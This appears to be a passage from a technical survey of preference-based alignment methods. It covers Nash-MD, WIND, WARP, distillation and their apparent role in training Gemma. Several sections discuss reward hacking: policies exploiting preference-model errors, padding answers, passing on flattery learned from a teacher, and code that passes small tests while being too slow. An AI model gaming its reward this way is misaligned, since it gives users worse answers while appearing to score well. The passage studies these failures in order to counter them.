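Another argument for preference models concerns distribution shift, one of the two causes of reward hacking discussed in the WARM paper. Munos and colleagues prove that when Bradley–Terry doesn't fit the preferences exactly, the scores depend on which answers were in the training data. If most of the answers in the circle example were B, A would mostly be compared with B and would score highest. If most were C, B would score highest. An ideal preference model avoids this because it learns the probability for each pair, whatever the mix. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a real one still has limited data and will be less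 accurate on unfamiliar answers.

### Nash-MD

An equilibrium is harder to find than a maximum. The best reply to a policy that always answers A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A again. Many algorithms cycle like this, and only the average of all their past policies converges, but storing every past version of a large language model would take too much memory. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the last policy converges only with careful, conservative updates.

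Munos and colleagues first add a KL penalty for both players, which gives the game exactly one equilibrium. With μ for the anchor and τ for the strength of the penalty, the first player's payoff is

P(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ μ).

Their algorithm, Nash-MD (for mirror descent), then repeats two operations with a step size η:

π_mix(y) is proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ)

π_new(y) is proportional to π_mix(y) · exp( η · P(y beats π_mix) ).

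Nash-MD blends the current policy with a fixed reference policy, then raises the probability of answers that tend to be preferred to the blend's. "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" proves that, if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the regularization strength. Because this bound applies to the latest policy, the algorithm doesn't need to store earlier ones.

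The proof assumes that the model stores a separate probability for every possible answer and that win rates are known exactly. The bound is also loose when the penalty is weak. For τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the values in the paper's main comparison, it is 12.5, roughly the divergence between a model and Best-of-700,000 sampling from that model. The theorem does not cover the version for language models, which takes a single gradient step where the theory requires a full optimisation, blends the models one token at a time, and sets the blend independently of τ.

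Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, later proved faster convergence for another algorithm without any KL penalty, assuming that some equilibrium gives every possible answer a positive probability. This assumption fits the three-answer circle better than real text, where most possible answers are nonsense and should have zero probability.

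### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested their method on TL;DR, the Reddit dataset also used in the WARM experiments. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model agreed with human choices on about 78% of test pairs and the reward model on 76%. They trained each policy for 10,000 steps. To compare two policies, they had PaLM 2 Large judge 2,000 pairs of summaries. The table shows how the results varied with the opponent used in training, which ranged from the current policy (a blend of 0) to the fixed SFT model (a blend of 1).

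| Share of the SFT model in the opponent | Win rate against SFT | Win rate against standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (SFT only) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Opponents close to the current policy clearly worked better than the fixed SFT model. The evidence that blending beats pure self-play is weaker. As the blend changes, the win rate against RLHF falls from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rises to 56.1%. These swings are larger than the sampling error of about 2 points, so chance variation in training probably accounts for part of the best result. "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" states that its aim was not to show that Nash learning is superior, since the comparison also depends on the quality of the preference and reward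 models.

They suggest that the policy trained only against the SFT model may have engaged in "preference hacking", exploiting the preference model's errors about that one opponent. A simpler explanation is that the policy looks badly optimised rather than over-optimised in their own results. It was trained to maximise its score against the SFT model, as judged by the training preference model and after the KL penalty, yet its score of 0.933 was the lowest of all the trained policies.

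### Errors that survive at the equilibrium

If the preference model is wrong, the equilibrium can be wrong too. Suppose that people prefer the concise answer from the earlier example, but the preference model gives the padded one a 60% chance of winning. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium is to pad every time. With τ = 0.008 and an anchor that pads 10% of the time, the policy would still pad more than 99.99% of the time. A preference model can't produce an extreme score, since probabilities stop at 1, but when the penalty is weak, a modest and consistent error is enough to make the policy choose the worse answer almost every time.

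Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, give a general bound for methods that choose among a fixed model's answers. They measure a policy's failure by the best rival's win rate against it minus its own worst win rate, a gap that is zero at the true equilibrium. Their method, Best-of-Nash, draws N answers, compares every pair and plays the equilibrium among them. Its gap is at most 3εC if N is large enough, where ε is the preference model's typical error on the fixed model's answers and C is one divided by the probability of that model's rarest answer. If the error is 2 percentage points and the rarest answer has a probability of 10%, the bound is 0.6, which would allow a rival to win 80% of the time.

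They also construct cases in which no method can do better than a constant times εC. C can be very large because language models give some answers tiny probabilities. Their method still matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model on TL;DR, so the result doesn't mean that such methods fail in practice. But solving the game more exactly can't make up for a preference model that is wrong about rare answers.

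### Where repeated Best-of-N ends up

BOND and Nash learning are closely related. In *Faster WIND* (2024), Yang, Mei and colleagues prove that repeating Best-of-N leads to the equilibrium of a game much like the one in Nash learning, except that each player maximises the average logarithm of an answer's win rate. Without a KL penalty, repeated Best-of-N also reaches an equilibrium of the ordinary win-rate game. With a small penalty, the difference between the two games' solutions shrinks exponentially as the penalty weakens.

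In this theory a single reward determines every comparison, so preferences can't form a cycle. Without a penalty, the equilibrium is to always give the highest-scoring answer. The theorem therefore confirms what the padding example suggested, that repeated Best-of-N converges to the answer the reward model scores highest, even if that answer is bad.

Yang and colleagues used the connection to build a more efficient algorithm, WIND, and compared it on Llama-3-8B with a variant of J-BOND and with SPPO, a self-play method. Over three rounds, WIND's score on MT-Bench rose from 7.99 to 8.20 out of 10, while the J-BOND variant fell from 7.86 to 7.78 and SPPO from 8.03 to 7.91. SPPO stayed ahead on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The differences are small, and the comparison did not include J-BOND as published.

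### A later test of Nash-style training

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization, a 2024 method designed to reach the same equilibrium. In each of three rounds, they sampled several answers from the policy, added one from GPT-4o, had GPT-4o rate them all, and trained the policy on pairs with clearly different ratings. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. When larger open models from the same families replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the Llama model kept 62% of its gain and the Mistral model kept 82%.

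GPT-4o was also the judge, and the team cite evidence that a judge favours models trained on its own output. Each result comes from a single run. The team also point out that the theory's convergence guarantees don't apply to the practical method.

The experiment also can't show whether an equilibrium helps with circular preferences. The team built the pairs from GPT-4o's ratings of each answer on a scale, so a prompt's pairs in any one round always follow a single order. The stronger model's answers seem to matter more. In a separate set of runs, leaving them out was one of three changes that each lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points.

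## WARP, distillation and the training of Gemma

*WARP* (Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies; Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) averages policies trained against a reward model, whereas WARM averages reward models. The aim is to get more reward for the same KL divergence from the SFT model. WARP averages weights in the anchor, between separate training runs, and between the trained model and the one it started from.

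### A moving anchor

WARP's anchor starts as the SFT model. As in J-BOND, it then moves a small part of the way towards the current policy after every training step, in this case 1%:

θ_anchor ← (1 − μ) · θ_anchor + μ · θ_policy, with μ = 0.01.

This is an exponential moving average, in which the share of the old weights shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The SFT weights make up 37% of the anchor after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. The main runs lasted 9,000 steps, so for most of that time the KL penalty kept the policy close to an average of its own recent versions. It limited how fast the policy changed, but not how far it ended up from the SFT model.

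The team tested this on Gemma 7B, which they trained with REINFORCE for conversation. With the SFT model as a fixed anchor and β at 0.1, the reward levelled off at about −0.62. With β at 0.01, the reward matched the moving anchor's at low KL divergence but levelled off at about −0.46, while the moving anchor reached higher rewards. With no penalty, the reward rose quickly, but the KL divergence reached 200 after about 1,000 steps and the team stopped the run.

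### Spherical merging

WARP next trains M policies from the same starting model, each with its own moving anchor and with the prompts in a different order. It then merges the changes that the runs made to the weights, δ = θ_run − θ_init. For two runs,

θ_merged = θ_init + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · δ₂,

where Ω is the angle between the two changes and λ sets the mix, with 0.5 for equal parts. This is spherical linear interpolation, which follows an arc between the two changes instead of a straight line. The team applied it separately to each of the model's 28 layers.

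The arc matters because the changes were nearly perpendicular. If δ₁ and δ₂ each have length 1 and meet at exactly 90 degrees, their ordinary average, ½δ₁ + ½δ₂, has length √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.71, so averaging pulls the model back towards its starting point. The spherical formula gives each change a coefficient of 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the result has length √(½ + ½) = 1. With more runs the ordinary average shrinks further, to 0.45 for five perpendicular changes.

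At the midpoint, spherical interpolation and ordinary averaging move the model in the same direction, but spherical interpolation moves it 41% further. In the experiments, spherical interpolation produced a policy with a higher reward than either of the two policies it merged, at a slightly higher KL divergence. Ordinary averaging lowered the KL divergence but did less to increase the reward.

The formula also suggests why a merged policy can outperform both of the policies it combines. Nearly perpendicular changes can still have a small part in common, and spherical merging makes that part 41% larger while shrinking the parts unique to each run by 29%. This helps if the common part improves the answers. But the runs share a reward model, so if both learned to exploit it in the same way, merging may strengthen the exploit too.

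### Interpolating back towards the start

The last kind of averaging moves the merged model part of the way back:

θ_η = (1 − η) · θ_init + η · θ_merged.

Setting η to 1 keeps the merged model, and 0 restores the starting one. Values in between give different trade-offs between reward and KL divergence without further training.

Ramé and colleagues found that as η falls, the KL divergence falls proportionally faster than the reward. For small changes in the weights, KL divergence grows approximately with the square of the change, which helps to explain this result. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses this standard approximation to analyse moving anchors. If the reward rises roughly in proportion to the change in weights, a model 30% of the way to the merged one keeps about 30% of the gain in reward with only 9% of the divergence. Real training runs make larger changes, so these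 figures are only a guide.

In the experiments, the interpolated models had higher rewards at a given KL divergence than the checkpoints saved during training. Merging more policies improved the results, up to the five that the team tried. WARP then repeats the procedure, usually starting the next round from the model at η = 0.3.

### Results on Gemma 7B

The team ran five rounds with two policies in each. They compared the resulting models' answers with those of three Mistral models, using the same −1.5 to 1.5 scale as in the BOND tests. The second column shows the total training steps across all runs so far.

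| Model | Total steps | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's release | – | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with a moving anchor | 9,000 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 18,000 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 32,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 46,000 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 56,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
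| WARP, round 5 | 66,000 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

A single run with a moving anchor did about as well as Google's own release. The first full round of WARP added 0.05 to 0.07, and the next two rounds together added 0.03 to 0.05. But by then WARP had used about five times as many training steps as the single run. The comparison has no unmerged run of that length, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from merging and how much from more training.

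The reward at a given KL divergence rose through all five rounds, though by less each time, while the scores against the Mistral models stopped improving after the third. The reward comes from the same model that was used to train the policy. The WARM experiments used a larger reward model as an independent check, but for WARP the team trained with the largest one available, so they couldn't do the same. They acknowledge that its scores match human preferences well only near the SFT model, and that a policy can exploit it further away. A better curve of reward against KL divergence therefore doesn't by itself show less reward hacking. The later rounds may have gained reward without improving the answers, though differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in the Mistral scores between rounds are too small to settle this.

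The benchmark results are a better sign that the policy kept its general abilities:

| Test | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 55.6% | 66.8% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 25.6% | 31.0% |
| MBPP, programming | 39.0% | 45.4% |
| HumanEval, programming | 46.9% | 50.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 53.1% | 58.8% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 56.4% | 57.6% |

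Every score went up, so the long training did not weaken mathematics, programming or general knowledge. But Gemma 1.1 is a separate release rather than a model trained the same way without merging, so these gains don't measure what WARP contributed.

Ramé and colleagues call WARP's extra training computation "a feature rather than a bug" because developers can use it to produce a better model. The runs in each round can happen in parallel, and the result is a single model that takes no more computation to use than any other. They also compare the procedure to distributed training, in which collaborators could share their trained weights while keeping their data and reward models private. They do not claim that WARP fully solves misalignment, and they recommend repeated safety assessments if developers adopt this kind of iterative training.

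### Later work on moving anchors and merged policies

Zhang and Ba applied the moving anchor, previously used for conversation, to reasoning and web search. WARP subtracts one penalty from the reward for the whole answer, which in effect penalises each token for the divergence of every token after it. In long chains of reasoning those penalties add up, so Zhang and Ba penalise each token only for its own divergence. They also calculate that a moving anchor is stable only if the learning rate, multiplied by β and by the maximum curvature of the KL divergence, stays below 1 plus the share of the old anchor kept at each step. Above that limit, each correction towards the anchor overshoots by more than the last. The derivation assumes that the gradient and the curvature change slowly.

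They added both changes, the moving anchor and a more accurate estimate of KL divergence, to GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for reasoning models. With both in place, a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 50.8% to 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. A model with 3 billion parameters, answering questions with a search engine, rose from 29.7% to 45.8% on HotpotQA and from 12.8% to 34.7% on Bamboogle. A program can check the answers to these tasks, so the results show that a moving anchor helps a policy learn from a reliable reward, but not whether it helps when the reward is unreliable.

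Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, combined policies to counter a known exploit, in which a program passes small tests but is too slow for large inputs. The researchers, most of them at Meta, started from one SFT model and trained one policy with a loose reward that used only small tests and another with a strict reward that used all the tests. The difference between the two policies' weights represented the tendency to write slow programs. When the team moved the weights along the line from the loose policy past the strict one, the resulting programs exceeded their time and memory limits less often than programs from any of the training runs.

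On hard problems, however, wrong answers became more common as the slow programs disappeared, so the share of problems solved hardly changed. Going too far along the line also produced answers in an unusable format. The benefit was faster programs. On 141 problems that both models solved, those from a model twice as far along the line ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's.

Spherical merging also goes beyond the straight line between two trained policies, but WARP trains both policies on the same reward, so the difference between them reveals little about any exploit. Zheng and colleagues could isolate an exploit because they knew what it was and could build a reward that encouraged it. Developers often don't know a reward model's weaknesses in advance.

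### Learning from a teacher

A small model can also learn from the output of a larger one. In distillation, a teacher model reads a text and gives a probability for every possible next token, and the student is trained to minimise

− Σ P_teacher(token | text so far) · log P_student(token | text so far),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the teacher gives 70% to one word and 25% to another, the student learns that both are reasonable, whereas the text itself contains only one of them.

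Distillation usually trains the student on a fixed collection of texts, which creates a mismatch between training and use. Once deployed, the student continues text that it wrote itself, including any mistakes, such as 7 × 8 = 54. Texts by people or by a strong teacher contain few such mistakes, so the student has had little training in recovering from them.

Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, with Bachem as last author, addressed this in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (ICLR 2024). In their method, Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every position in that answer, so the student learns from its own mistakes. With T5 language models as students, GKD outperformed distillation on fixed texts in summarisation, translation and arithmetic. Developers can also train a student with GKD and a reward at the same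 time.

GKD gives feedback on every token, whereas a reward model usually gives one score for a whole answer. When GKD is used alone, the student also has no reward model to exploit. But the student learns to imitate the teacher, so a teacher that picked up padding or flattery from its own RLHF would pass these on. Research on the method continues with *ReOrder-OPD* (2026), which concerns the order in which the student sees its prompts and cites other work from the same year on long reasoning and on small models that act as agents.

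Bachem also co-authored two 2024 papers on methods that let users choose trade-offs after training. *Conditional Language Policy* trains one model on many different weightings of several rewards, so users can later choose, for example, how much conciseness to trade for detail. *Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation* trains a music model to reproduce the output of a slower procedure that improves quality but reduces variety, and adds a reward for variety. Users can then balance the two by interpolating between the weights of a model trained for quality and one trained for variety. A third 2024 paper, *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infers a reward from example texts instead of only training the model to predict their next token.

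### What went into Gemma

Google DeepMind's technical reports on Gemma describe the training of the released models, though briefly.

| Model | Distillation after pre-training | Reward models | Policy training and merging | Bachem's listed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2024) | On the student's own answers, citing GKD | One about ten times the size of the policy | RLHF, then averaging of models, citing WARP | Core contributor |
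| Gemma 3 (2025) | An improved method with a large teacher, citing GKD | Weight-averaged, citing WARM, alongside other rewards | Improved versions of BOND and WARP | Technical advisor |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | "Similar" to Gemma 3, no method named | No method named | No method named | Core contributor |

For Gemma 2, the developers averaged models from several runs of their training pipeline with different settings. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) cites WARP for this step but doesn't mention a moving anchor, spherical interpolation or repeated rounds, so the citation may cover only the general idea of merging policies. In the paper's test of distillation, a model with 2 billion parameters averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks after learning from a larger teacher, compared with 60.3 after ordinary training on the same amount of text. But this test isn't evidence for GKD, because it concerned pre-training,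 where the student learns from existing texts.

The clearest statement of these methods' role in training Gemma is in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which says the reinforcement-learning phase was based on improved versions of BOND, WARM and WARP. It doesn't explain the improvements. The rewards came from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, the results of running code, and the known answers to mathematics problems. A policy can't earn the mathematics reward by sounding convincing, as it might with a learned reward model.

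The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 89.0% on MATH, up from 55.6% for the Gemma 2 model of the same size. In blind comparisons by human raters, its preliminary rating was 1338, against 1220 for Gemma 2, a gap at which the newer model should win about two comparisons in three. Google DeepMind attributes gains in mathematics, conversation and instruction-following to the new post-training recipe as a whole. The published tests isolate the effects of choices such as the attention layers, the image resolution and the size of the teacher in pre-training, but none measures the effect of removing BOND, WARM or WARP. Some of the improvement in mathematics may well come from the rewards based on known answers.

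The use of these methods in Gemma 3 shows that Google DeepMind adopted them, but not how much they contributed. It is also not an independent endorsement, because Ramé, Johan Ferret and Nino Vieillard, who co-wrote both WARM and WARP, are among Gemma 3's co-first authors.

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes post-training only as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Some of the earlier methods therefore probably remained in use, but the report doesn't name any.

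Bachem's listed roles show that he took part in Gemma's development, but not which work he did on the models. He also co-wrote the GKD, BOND, WARM and WARP papers, which the Gemma 3 report cites, among other works, in its account of post-training. Two other co-authors of BOND, WARM and WARP describe themselves as leading Gemma's post-training. Dadashi, in *Robert Dadashi's Homepage*, dates his leadership from late 2023 and lists Gemma 1, 2, 3 and 3n. Léonard Hussenot writes that he leads the team.

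Dadashi and Hussenot also worked on Google's Gemini models. Dadashi built the RLHF layer for the first version of Bard, the chatbot that became the Gemini app, and in 2025 led post-training for Gemini Nano v3, a model that runs on phones. Hussenot contributed to post-training for several versions of Bard and Gemini. The methods could plausibly have reached Gemini through them, but this doesn't establish that they did. Google DeepMind has said that Gemini 1.5 also used some form of distillation.
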